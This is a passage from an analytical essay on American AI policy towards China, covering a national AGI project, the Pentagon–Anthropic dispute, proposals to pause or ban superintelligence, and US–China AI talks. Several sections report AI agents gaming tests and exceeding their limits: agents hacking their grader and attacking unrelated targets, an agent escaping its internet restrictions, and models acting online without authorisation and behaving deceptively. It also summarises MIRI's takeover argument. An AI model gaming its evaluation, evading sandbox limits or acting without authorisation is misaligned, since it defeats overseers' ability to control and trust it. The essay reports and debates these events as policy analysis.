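1 − 0.97⁴ ≈ 11.5%.

A single project as careful as each of the four laboratories would lower the risk to 3%. If officials told it to win at any cost and its risk rose to 15%, the country would be better off with the four laboratories. The instructions developers work under matter more than the number of developers, and in 2024 the commission called for a race.

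*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) addresses this problem in a future where the US government has taken direct control of AGI development. It identifies four priorities and seven safety features that could reduce the risk. These are useful to people who expect such a project, whether or not they want one, but the features would help only if officials kept them under pressure to hurry.

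Other safety advocates want several countries to run the project together. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium. It would be the only body allowed to develop advanced AI, and its members would forbid such work everywhere else. This would end both the race between countries and the competition between companies. But China would have to join or stop developing advanced AI, so the proposal depends on the kind of international agreement that most hawks distrust.

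Aschenbrenner's coalition was narrower. He wanted Britain, Japan, South Korea and NATO countries to pool their resources with the United States, partly because allies could restrain one another's use of the technology. Countries outside the group, including China, would receive some of the technology's peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects. A hawk could support this plan because the United States and its allies would win the race before negotiating. A safety advocate could object that the race would still go through its dangerous period, before anyone has won.

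### What the government is doing now

The federal programme most often called a Manhattan Project for AI is the Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order on 24 November 2025. The order compared the mission's urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project's. It directed the Energy Department to combine AI models, the national laboratories' supercomputers and the government's scientific data into one platform, where AI agents would test hypotheses and automate parts of research. In December the department signed agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Nvidia.

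The Genesis Mission is a science programme meant to speed up work in fields such as energy and materials. It does not direct anyone to build AGI or give the government control of a frontier laboratory. It could still make a later AGI project easier, because it is bringing together secure computers, valuable data and people who know how to use both.

Military spending on AI has grown quickly from a low base. Transformer reported that the Pentagon's AI budget request rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Microsoft alone has invested about seven times the 2024 figure in OpenAI. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. Under these contracts, the companies adapt their models to military work but still decide what to train next.

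| Arrangement | Closest American example | How it differs from a project to build AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Public funding for science | Genesis Mission | It aims at scientific discoveries and uses companies' models |
| Partnership | Military contracts; testing of new models before release | The laboratories still compete and choose what to train |
| Nationalised laboratories | None | The government owns no frontier laboratory |
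| Secret military programme | None known | It would need chips and electricity on a scale that is hard to hide |

The government moved some way towards a partnership in June 2026, when it intervened over Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. The intervention gave officials a say only in the release of finished models, while an AGI project would also give them a say in training.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute over military contracts has tested the claim that elected officials should control powerful AI. Anthropic, which already supplied its Claude models for classified military work, asked for assurances that the government would not use them for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions. In early 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk. The label lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its contracts, and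 officials had previously associated it with firms tied to foreign adversaries.

The designation led to two lawsuits under different laws, with opposite results. In August a federal court in California found that one version of the designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the other version, two to one. According to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling was still in force in mid-November.

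The government has a serious argument. A company that makes fighter aircraft does not choose their targets, and nobody elected Dario Amodei. An AI supplier can also change how its product behaves after the sale, which few weapons makers can do. A commander who relies on a model in battle needs to know that its developer will not alter it over a policy disagreement.

But the Pentagon could have dealt with that danger by buying from someone else, or by insisting on a copy of the model that Anthropic could not change. The designation went further and punished Anthropic for the terms on which it would sell. Anthropic's two limits, on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, also concern abuses that people fear from a national project. *Superintelligence Strategy* expects that a government with powerful AI would use mass surveillance to entrench itself, and autonomous weapons would replace the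 soldiers who might refuse an illegal order.

People with hawkish records on China took different sides. Hegseth, who has warned that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could be imminent, led the campaign against Anthropic. Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, has spent years trying to keep Chinese technology out of American networks. He questioned whether politics had driven the decision more than careful analysis. A hawk can defend Hegseth's position because it protects the military's freedom to use AI as it sees fit against China, or Warner's because it keeps a leading American developer available to the military.

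Some safety advocates want a state project because they think company executives should not control superintelligence. They can hardly also insist that an executive decide what the army may do with Claude, a difficulty that Anthropic's supporters sometimes don't admit. They could instead ask Congress to set the limits. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Democrats' incoming committee chairs have promised to investigate AI companies, surveillance and the White House's ties to industry. A law against mass surveillance with AI would bind the Pentagon whichever company supplied the model. It would matter even more if the laboratory were nationalised, because no supplier could then refuse to let its model be used for surveillance.

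## Calls to pause or prohibit superintelligence

A national AGI project would put officials in charge of the race, but the race would go on. Other proposals would slow it down or end it. People often call all of them a "pause", although they differ over who has to stop, for how long, and whether China has to stop as well:

- Under a slower pace, developers keep training models but take more time between generations, so that safety work can catch up.
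- In a company pause, one developer stops some of its own training, usually to fix a fault it has found.
- A national pause would stop the developers in one country, by law or court order, while foreign developers carried on.
- An international prohibition would forbid anyone to build superintelligence until the world had met certain conditions. Weaker AI would stay legal.

Safety advocates are split between prohibiting superintelligence and slowing its development. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on catastrophic risks, want a prohibition. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a slower pace but wrote in November 2026 that stopping is "both infeasible and undesirable". In July of that year, 1,134 employees of AI laboratories signed a letter asking the government to build the means to pace development.

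Opponents of a ban often expect it to fail. They argue that law-abiding developers would stop while secret ones continued, and that chips would accumulate during the ban, so progress could accelerate suddenly when it ended. A national pause offers the least protection against catastrophe, since a foreign developer could still cause one. The closest proposal to a national pause in Congress is Bernie Sanders's bill to halt new data centres until safety legislation passes.

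### The October 2025 statement

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its Statement on Superintelligence. The signatories call only for a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence", which governments should not lift before there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

The same institute had organised an open letter in March 2023 that asked all AI labs to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The 2025 statement has no time limit, but it covers only systems that would outperform all people at nearly every mental task. Companies could keep improving chatbots and drug discovery tools below that threshold.

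The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern AI; Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak; Susan Rice, Barack Obama's national security adviser; and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Steve Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck, from the nationalist right, also signed, but the heads of the leading American AI laboratories did not.

The statement leaves out who would enforce the ban, who would judge whether scientists agreed, and how to recognise a system that was about to become superintelligent. These omissions probably made it easier for Rice and Bannon to sign the same text. For a China hawk, the most important omission is whether the ban would cover China. A ban passed only by Congress would bind only American laboratories, while a treaty could also bind Chinese ones, and the signatories did not specify which they wanted.

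### The argument for a ban

MIRI has argued for a ban in the most detail. Its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and its president, Nate Soares, set out the case in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has five main premises:

1. Developers do not write a model's goals into it. They adjust billions of numbers until its behaviour scores well, and nobody can read its goals off the numbers.
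2. A system trained this way will probably end up pursuing something its trainers did not intend. Evolution gave people a taste for sugar because sugar supplied energy, and people went on to invent sweeteners that supply none.
3. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to interfere. A superintelligence would be able to secure both, and people would die as a result.
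4. Developers cannot solve this by trial and error. They can test their methods only on systems too weak to escape, but the methods have to work the first time on a system that could.
5. The outcome is the same whichever company or country builds it.

If all five are true, nobody should build superintelligence with present methods. One reckless developer would be enough to cause the disaster, so a ban would have to be worldwide. Yudkowsky wrote in 2023 that governments should be willing to enforce such a ban by destroying a rogue data centre from the air.

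Few researchers dispute the first premise, and Amodei mainly disputes the fourth. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that he thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak to deceive anyone, so studying their faults was like learning human psychology from bacteria. He now calls current models an "almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI goes wrong, and thinks that an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the danger.

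Amodei's comparison also supports MIRI's case. If experiments on 2023 models revealed little about 2026 models, experiments on today's models may reveal little about a superintelligence. His argument works only if the gap between present and future systems is smaller than the one he described, or if the extra time is long enough for researchers to study each generation before building the next.

The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 supports both sides. OpenAI's agents attacked targets that had nothing to do with their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. They pursued the score instead of what OpenAI wanted, which is roughly what the second premise predicts. But people noticed, investigated and changed their methods, as they would after any other engineering failure. MIRI would reply that people could do this only because the agents were not yet strong enough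 to stop them.

### September 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic published a report on its progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. Public alarm followed three months later, after Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, announced on 8 September that he was resigning from Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing towards self-improving systems without enough caution. Kanchwala's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* reported that he wanted companies to coordinate and did not think decisions about safety should be made only inside them. His posts reached 100 million people, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit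 saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

Amodei published his essay four days later and gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The second was that the Hugging Face agents had shown what a badly aligned group of agents would try to do. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

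Amodei proposed three steps. In the first, each frontier company would give outside evaluators the same access as an employee, so they could examine how it trains its models as well as the finished models. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. In the second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help where the law was an obstacle. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei stressed that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

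He asked Washington to maintain its pressure on China while this went on, by continuing to deny it advanced chips and chipmaking equipment and by acting against smuggling and the renting of chips abroad.

Sam Altman said the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reported that Elon Musk agreed AI should slow down and that leaders at Google also supported a coordinated slowdown. But Altman added that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

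When reporters asked Trump about the idea on 13 September, he said the United States was ahead of China and he wanted to keep it that way. He conceded that "we can put guardrails", but said "negative forces" were raising the subject and the things they warned of "won't happen" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). The next day he wrote that the country needed only a "SMART PRESIDENT".

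China rejected the plan as well. Its commerce ministry said the essay showed once again that Washington wanted "technological hegemony" in AI. Stan (2026) noted in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* that the ministry had treated one executive's blog post as if it were White House policy. The *Global Times*, a Communist Party newspaper, quoted the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, who complained, accurately, that Amodei wanted China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead.

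Trump did accept some safety measures on 29 September, when he and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord's title is misleading because Trump had ordered federal agencies that day to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's four layers of checks: controls on models during training and use, an internal team to test the controls, an outside auditor, and a committee of the board. Companies are not required to do any of this, though Trump called the accord morally binding, and it does not limit how fast they may develop AI.

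In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlining a law that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". He still wanted export controls and opposed a pause, partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He softened slightly in December, according to EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Slowdown Needs Coordination Among Major Powers*, saying a temporary halt might be worth considering if other major countries joined, though he doubted that it would last.

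### The American critics

The Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet with a hawkish line on foreign policy, argued in *Hey Dario* (2026) that pacing AI together with China would give up America's edge. The editorial told Amodei and his colleagues to "shut up and code" and did not mention the chip controls he wanted to keep.

The editors also quoted with approval David Sacks, a member of the tech right whose complaint had little to do with China. Sacks said that Amodei should slow down if he wanted to, and "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission". He thought the companies wanted to suspend antitrust law so they could form a cartel, and to replace product liability with a regulator's approval. Sacks and the hawks can agree about this essay, but unlike many of them, he has pushed to sell American chips abroad.

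Elliot Leavy, writing for the British opinion site UnHerd, is harder to classify. In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026), he says a country can win either by owning the open-weight models that everyone else builds on or by reaching superintelligence first. The first is close to the tech right's idea of winning by market share, and the second is Aschenbrenner's. He thinks Amodei's plan endangers both, because nobody can withdraw an open-weight model after its release and because a slower developer may reach superintelligence second.

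Leavy is right that requiring developers to be able to recall their models would exclude open-weight models. But if the rule covered only frontier models, it would not affect most American open models, which are well behind the frontier. His point about arriving second is more serious.

### Whether a slowdown gives away the lead

If American developers stop for a year, or work at half speed for two, and Chinese developers do not slow down, the United States loses a year of its lead. Amodei wants development to take an extra year or two, and recent estimates of the lead run from almost nothing to nine months. With an estimated lead of eight months, a year's delay would put China four months ahead. His plan therefore fails as a purely American policy, and the Free Beacon's editors would be right to reject that version of it.

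Amodei answers that China would slow down too, by agreement, and that chip controls would hold it back. Anthropic has argued that Chinese laboratories have world-class talent and lag only because they lack computing power. If tighter controls added a year to the American lead, developers could spend that year on safety and still keep their current lead. But controls have been in place since 2022, and Anthropic itself says that Chinese laboratories have stayed close by exploiting loopholes. It would be risky to slow down before the controls had lengthened the lead.

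A third answer is that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, which many hawks believe rely on copying American models. In September three American security agencies called distillation the core of six Chinese companies' strategy. If that is true, those companies would have less to copy when American models improved more slowly. Suppose Chinese developers lose half a month for every month American ones lose. A year's delay would then shorten the American lead by six months, so a lead of eight months would shrink to two. A hawk can doubt that Chinese companies rely so heavily on distillation, as Ryan Fedasiuk does when he says that Washington exaggerates it. But hawks can't easily argue both that China depends on American models and that it would keep advancing at full speed without new ones.

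mtslive, in *America First*, asks whether the United States could slow down alone, on the grounds that no other country can produce a frontier model. That was a stronger point before Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* tries a different approach. China, on this account, expects to trail in models by a year or two and hopes to win by putting AI into robots, drones and missile targeting sooner. A delay in training would not affect that contest much. But a hawk could draw the opposite lesson, that a country slow to use its AI needs a bigger lead in models to make up for it.

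### Whether a company can stop alone

OpenAI had already tested Sacks's claim. On 18 August it announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning, the part of training in which a model improves by trial and error, for two weeks on its newest models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the Hugging Face incident and early signs that a coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. By the time of the announcement, some of the work had resumed, but the largest planned run was still on hold. Liu Xiaojie (刘晓洁, 2026) reports in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, that Altman expected the delay to affect later releases but not the next one.

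OpenAI stopped again on 20 September, after an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. This time it paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). It restarted on 1 October. By late October it had decided to cut off internet access during frontier training altogether, according to Campbell's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (2026).

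Sacks is right that a company can stop without permission. OpenAI did it twice, the second time a week after the president rejected a slowdown. The two pauses together took about 25 days, a small part of most estimates of the lead. The new monitoring may cause a longer delay. OpenAI estimated that it takes about 20% of the computing power used to run the monitored models. If all of a company's work required that much extra computing power and the company could not buy more chips, a year's work would take more than 14 months.

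These pauses had a limited purpose, though. OpenAI found a security flaw and stopped until it had dealt with it. If a company stopped for a year to study alignment, its competitors would overtake it and the danger would come from them instead. To avoid that, several companies would have to agree to slow down together, but competition law makes it risky for rivals to agree to limit what they produce. Amodei does need the government's help to arrange a joint slowdown, but he did not need it for a company to pause alone, and he did not claim to.

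### Whether the motive is commercial

Sacks argued that the companies have selfish reasons to slow down, since a model that caused a damaging cyberattack would expose its developer to enormous lawsuits, and customers prefer models that behave predictably. Karpf (2026), who belongs to neither camp, is just as suspicious in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He points out that Anthropic was leading the race when it asked for a slowdown, and was preparing to sell shares to the public. But unlike Sacks, who wants to leave the companies alone, Karpf concludes that they should not police themselves.

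The commercial explanation fits Anthropic better than OpenAI. OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, against more than $11.5 billion for Anthropic, and OpenAI's investors were already disappointed when it announced the August pause. It later postponed its own share offering, saying it wanted to continue its safety work. Liu also quotes sceptics who wondered whether "paused for safety" might become an excuse for a training run that had gone badly. Outsiders couldn't tell a safety pause from a failed run, which is a good argument for putting independent evaluators inside the laboratories, whatever the motive for a pause.

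The danger can be real even if the companies' motive is selfish. Britain's AI Security Institute, which sells no models, reported in August that the latest models from both companies had acted on the internet without authorisation during a routine test, and that some of their behaviour looked deceptive.

The warnings have since exposed the companies that made them to legal risk, even if executives only meant to impress investors. On 12 November the consumer group Public Citizen and other non-profits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and cite company leaders' own statements that AI could threaten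 humanity.

If the plaintiffs won, the result would be close to a national pause, because the five defendants build most of America's frontier models. Moonshot and DeepSeek could continue in China. The hawks' case is strongest against this kind of halt, and Amodei, whose company is one of the defendants, would agree. The suit is also awkward for Sacks, who would rather rely on liability than on a regulator, because the plaintiffs are using ordinary business law to ask for more than any regulator has proposed.

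### What a hawk could accept

The administration has shown how much delay it will tolerate. The draft order on model reviews that Trump shelved in May would have given the government 90 days to examine a model before release, according to PPC Land, against 30 in the one he signed. He told reporters in May that he did not want to get in the way of the lead over China. Trump does not speak for the hawks in Congress, but any hawk would have to weigh the same costs:

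| Proposal | Cost to the American lead | What a hawk would have to believe |
|---|---|---|
| Government test before release | Up to 30 days for each model, while training continues | The tests find faults that China could exploit |
| Company pause over a security fault | Weeks | The fault could expose secrets as well as cause accidents |
| American slowdown of a year | Up to a year | The lead is longer than that, or chip controls will make it so |
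| Speed limit agreed with China | Little, if both sides keep to it | Beijing would keep to it |
| International prohibition | Little, if both sides keep to it | The same, and that nobody could control a superintelligence |

The first two are achievable. Hawks who mainly want to obstruct China can already accept domestic security tests, and OpenAI's September pause addressed one of their concerns, since an agent that can escape to the internet might take secrets with it.

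The more radical proposals further down the table would reduce the American lead less than the moderate one above them. A ban that China also obeyed would leave the United States ahead in chips and in ordinary AI, and would remove the one technology that might let China overtake it in a single step. A hawk should therefore prefer an enforceable worldwide ban to a year of American restraint. Most hawks would say that no such ban could be enforced, so they object more to trusting Beijing than to stopping work on superintelligence.

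Amodei tried to make a slowdown acceptable to hawks by pairing it with chip controls, but Beijing cited those controls as a reason to reject the plan. He may not have won the hawks' support either. The bills that Tom Cotton, Jim Banks and Pete Ricketts want in the defence package, together with the Remote Access Security Act, cover nearly everything he asked for on chips. None of them would slow American laboratories.

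## Why China hawks distrust an AI agreement with Beijing

Most hawks do not expect China to keep to a limit on the pace of AI development or a ban on superintelligence. They argue that Beijing breaks its commitments and uses talks about AI to seek relief from chip controls. They suspect that Chinese officials who speak of AI safety mean the security of the Communist Party. They think a Chinese laboratory could cheat without anyone noticing. Some critics of the summits also worry that holding talks weakens America's will to compete, whatever the outcome.

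Chris McGuire makes the most detailed case in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, an essay he wrote shortly before Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. McGuire worked on arms control with Russia in the first Trump administration, then led US–China AI policy at the National Security Council under Joe Biden. He is now at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

### Beijing's record on promises

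McGuire writes that China has a poor record of keeping its arms control commitments. He adds that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they think concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. The strategists' views suggest that China will be slow to sign an agreement, but they are weaker evidence of whether it would keep one.

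The closest precedent is a September 2015 agreement in which Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. The agreement did not cover spying for military or political purposes, so each side could still hack the other's government. It also had no inspections or penalties.

At first China seemed to comply. In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported far fewer successful break-ins by groups based in China. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, and FireEye also linked it to Xi's military reforms and to American action against Chinese hackers. In December 2018 the Justice Department charged two men with hacking companies around the world in association with China's Ministry of State Security. Rod Rosenstein, then deputy attorney general,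 said the campaign broke China's 2015 promise. In *AI Safety*, a set of comments from the Center for European Policy Analysis (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026), Elly Rostoum doubted that the deal had ever had any teeth and said that any it had were "pretty much gone now".

Hawks can fairly cite this as a broken promise. Stolen trade secrets also resemble a hidden training run, since both are valuable and hard to trace. But the Obama administration was preparing sanctions when China signed, so Beijing had reason to expect penalties if the theft continued. The episode suggests that China is more likely to keep its promises when it expects to be punished for breaking them, and McGuire draws much the same conclusion about AI.

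China's trade promises have a mixed record. In November 2026 China was on track to buy the soybeans it had pledged for that year, but it had delivered only a fraction of its other promised farm purchases, according to AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a Reuters analysis. James Lewis's remark in September that none of China's past commitments had "particularly come to fruition" therefore looks too strong. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, told Reuters that the Chinese "won't fulfil their side of a promise all at once" and hold some of it back in case Washington becomes tougher. American officials can tolerate this in a soybean deal because they can count the shipments and respond. The same tactic would be far more dangerous in a deal to limit AI if they could not see what China was holding back.

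### Geneva and "chips for safety"

American and Chinese officials held their first formal dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The Americans sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese sent diplomats, who complained about export controls on chips. This account comes from McGuire, who helped run the American policy and so is not a neutral witness. But Scott Singer, who favours talks, gives the same account in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026). Singer works at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank that also brings American and Chinese AI experts together.

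Beijing's priorities had not changed much two years later. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests when he visited Washington in September 2026. China's partners also link safety to access to technology. Pakistan belongs to an AI cooperation organisation that China launched in July with 29 countries, none of them a major Western democracy. In September, it warned the UN Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". So there is strong evidence that China uses safety talks to ask for chips.

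Under a bargain called "chips for safety", the United States would grant the request by easing its export controls, and China would promise stronger safety measures in return. Singer favours talks but rejects this bargain outright, as does his colleague Matt Sheehan. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) argues that making advanced AI safe takes sustained effort on a changing problem, and that a government will not make that effort as a half-hearted concession to someone else. If Chinese officials only want to bargain, he would have the Americans walk away.

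The bargain would also be lopsided, because China could abandon a safety programme at any time and keep using the chips. Even a modest sale could matter. McGuire estimates that China will produce only about 2% as much AI computing power as American firms this year, so selling it another 2% of the American total would double its supply. American developers would then have a shorter lead and less reason to use any of it for safety work.

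Renting out the chips would avoid part of this problem, but hawks oppose that too, and Beijing would be unlikely to welcome an arrangement that let Washington cut off Chinese laboratories' access to them.

### From Lima to Shenzhen

Biden and Xi did reach one agreement on AI, at a summit in Lima in November 2024. They agreed that humans, never AI systems, would decide whether to use nuclear weapons. McGuire calls this sensible but thinks it is probably "a class of one", because he sees no other military capability for which both governments would willingly give up the advantages of AI.

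After Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the two governments agreed to set up an official dialogue on AI. They held the first session in New York in September, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met Vice-Premier He Lifeng a few days before Xi's state visit. Bessent said he had proposed that each country notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security.

In public, Trump sounded much less interested. He told the UN General Assembly that week that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. On the morning of the summit he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China wanted the same, and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Justice Department). A few hours later Xi stood next to him and spoke of keeping AI under human control.

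The summit produced an agreement on Bessent's idea. Both governments said they would set up a channel for handling AI incidents (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House also announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's new name for AI, and said the dialogue would meet again by November. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough for the channel or what each side would have to tell the other.

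Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is vaguer. It reports Xi saying that the two countries should coordinate against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". It does not mention a military agreement, the incident channel or the dialogue's promised November session.

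Both governments have confirmed they want the incident channel, but the evidence for the wider military pledge is Bessent's description of a private conversation. If he is right, McGuire was wrong to think that nuclear weapons were the only area where a pledge was possible. But the pledge would restrict both armies very little, because neither is likely to let software start a major operation. A rule about drones that choose their own targets would be a harder test of their willingness to accept limits, and Bessent did not describe one.

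### What Beijing means by safety

Kevin Allison said in the CEPA comments that the two countries define risk differently and that Beijing's overriding concern is to protect the Party. China's chatbot rules, which are mostly about speech, partly support his view. Xi's phrase "human control" is also ambiguous and could mean control by the Party.

But a government that cares only about staying in power still has a reason to fear AI that nobody can control. Emily Otto, another contributor, argued that either government would frantically try to stop an AI that began to improve itself and went badly wrong. Allison's point is a good reason to reject joint standards on what a chatbot may say, because those could help China export its censorship. It is a much weaker reason to reject rules against letting AI escape human control or help terrorists build a biological weapon. McGuire himself accepts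 that both countries have an interest in keeping terrorists from using AI to build such weapons, and that in the long run they will have to cooperate on it.

There is also evidence that Chinese researchers take extreme risks seriously. Singer cites the Shanghai AI Lab, which has developed its own tests for them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the lab's results were similar to Anthropic's. Sheehan adds that Chinese regulators, who began with controls on information, have since written strict rules for companion chatbots and are working on safeguards for AI agents. This shows that China has the expertise, but not that Xi would follow the experts' advice if it meant falling further behind. Even the American senators who want an agreement were unsure how consistently China applies its testing rules.

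Chinese academics have been more hopeful than most Americans. After the Beijing summit, an article from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI "promising" and welcomed a more pragmatic framework for discussing it. Chinese officials have been less welcoming when an American proposes limits together with chip controls, as Dario Amodei found in September.

### Cheating and the size of the lead

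McGuire writes that an AI agreement would be "impossible to verify". Whether that is true depends partly on how well technical methods can check chips and data centres, and on how soon the United States would need to catch cheating.

If the two countries agreed to develop AI at half speed and China secretly continued at full speed, it would gain half a month on the United States every month. If the American lead is eight months, as McGuire assumes, officials would have 16 months to discover the cheating before China caught up, but only six months if the lead is three. McGuire thinks much tighter export controls could extend the lead to between 18 and 24 months, which would give officials three to four years.

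This is a good argument for his policy of "maximum pressure", because a longer lead makes an agreement safer for the United States. But Beijing would be agreeing to stay further behind. McGuire expects it to sign anyway, because if China felt threatened by much stronger American AI, it would want limits on it. He also thinks China would then be more likely to comply, since it would fear that superior American models would detect any violation. If he is right about that, a country with a big enough lead could verify an agreement after all.

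The Cold War gives mixed support to the idea that a rival who is far behind will negotiate. The Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy in 1946, when only the United States had the bomb. It signed a partial test ban in 1963 while it was still well behind in warheads, but the Cuban missile crisis had frightened both governments a few months earlier. It accepted limits on long-range missiles in 1972, when it had roughly caught up. McGuire stresses the effect of the Cuban crisis and notes that China has never been through anything like it. He does not want to wait for an AI disaster to make China willing to negotiate, and he thinks pressure could do so instead. Pressure might also persuade Beijing to spend more on catching up.

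### Whether talks weaken the will to compete

Another objection is that negotiating could itself benefit Beijing, whatever an agreement contained. After Shenzhen, Kuo Yu-jen, who directs an institute for China studies at a Taiwanese university, said Xi had achieved his goal, which was to "keep dragging things out and keep talking". Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group thought that China had gained "strategic space", including some easing of American technology controls, while the United States had gained nothing.

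The timing of some decisions fits this worry. Trump and Xi agreed on a trade truce in South Korea in autumn 2025, and that December Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China. But Nvidia had its own reasons to lobby for those sales, and Washington tightened the controls again despite the talks of 2026. A new rule limiting China's access to advanced chips took effect the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The administration had been closing loopholes since a scandal at Nvidia over a suspected Chinese spy, and in this case the domestic scandal seems to have influenced chip policy more than the summits did.

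McGuire does not accept the objection either, since he wants talks and pressure at the same time. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that takes a hard line on Beijing, likewise expected contacts to continue after the May summit to manage tensions and test China's commitments. Neither McGuire nor Heritage goes as far as refusing to talk at all, though that would be the simplest policy for someone who believed all of the hawks' arguments. Refusing would also leave the two governments without a ready way to warn each other about an AI system that had escaped.

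### Pressure, parallel work or a treaty

McGuire would hold a dialogue with Beijing about AI safety alone and refuse to discuss export controls in it. Meanwhile, the United States would close the remaining loopholes in those controls, including smuggling and chip rentals. He does not expect the dialogue to achieve much at first, but it might build relationships that would become useful once China was ready to negotiate seriously.

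Sheehan expects more from the talks and less from a treaty. Under his approach, which he calls "AI safety in parallel", each country would make its own AI safer because it thought this was in its own interest, whatever the other did. The two would warn each other about new threats and share methods of testing for dangerous abilities, such as designing a new pathogen or evading a human operator. Neither would have to trust the other's promises. American experts can usually tell whether their Chinese counterparts have thought hard about a risk by questioning them in detail, which is useful even if nobody can be sure what the Chinese government will do.

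Sharing tests is risky because a method of testing for an ability can help someone build it. Sheehan suggests weighing how much safer a technique would make a model against how much more capable. If it would make a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he would want even an adversary to have it. Nobody can measure those effects so precisely, but the principle is reasonable. Singer would set firmer limits. He would not share specialised biological knowledge or the prompts that testers use to extract sensitive data from a model.

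A safety advocate could object that parallel work would not slow anyone down, because a country that does only what serves its own interest has no reason to accept a delay that the other might exploit. Sheehan admits that parallel work may prove insufficient.

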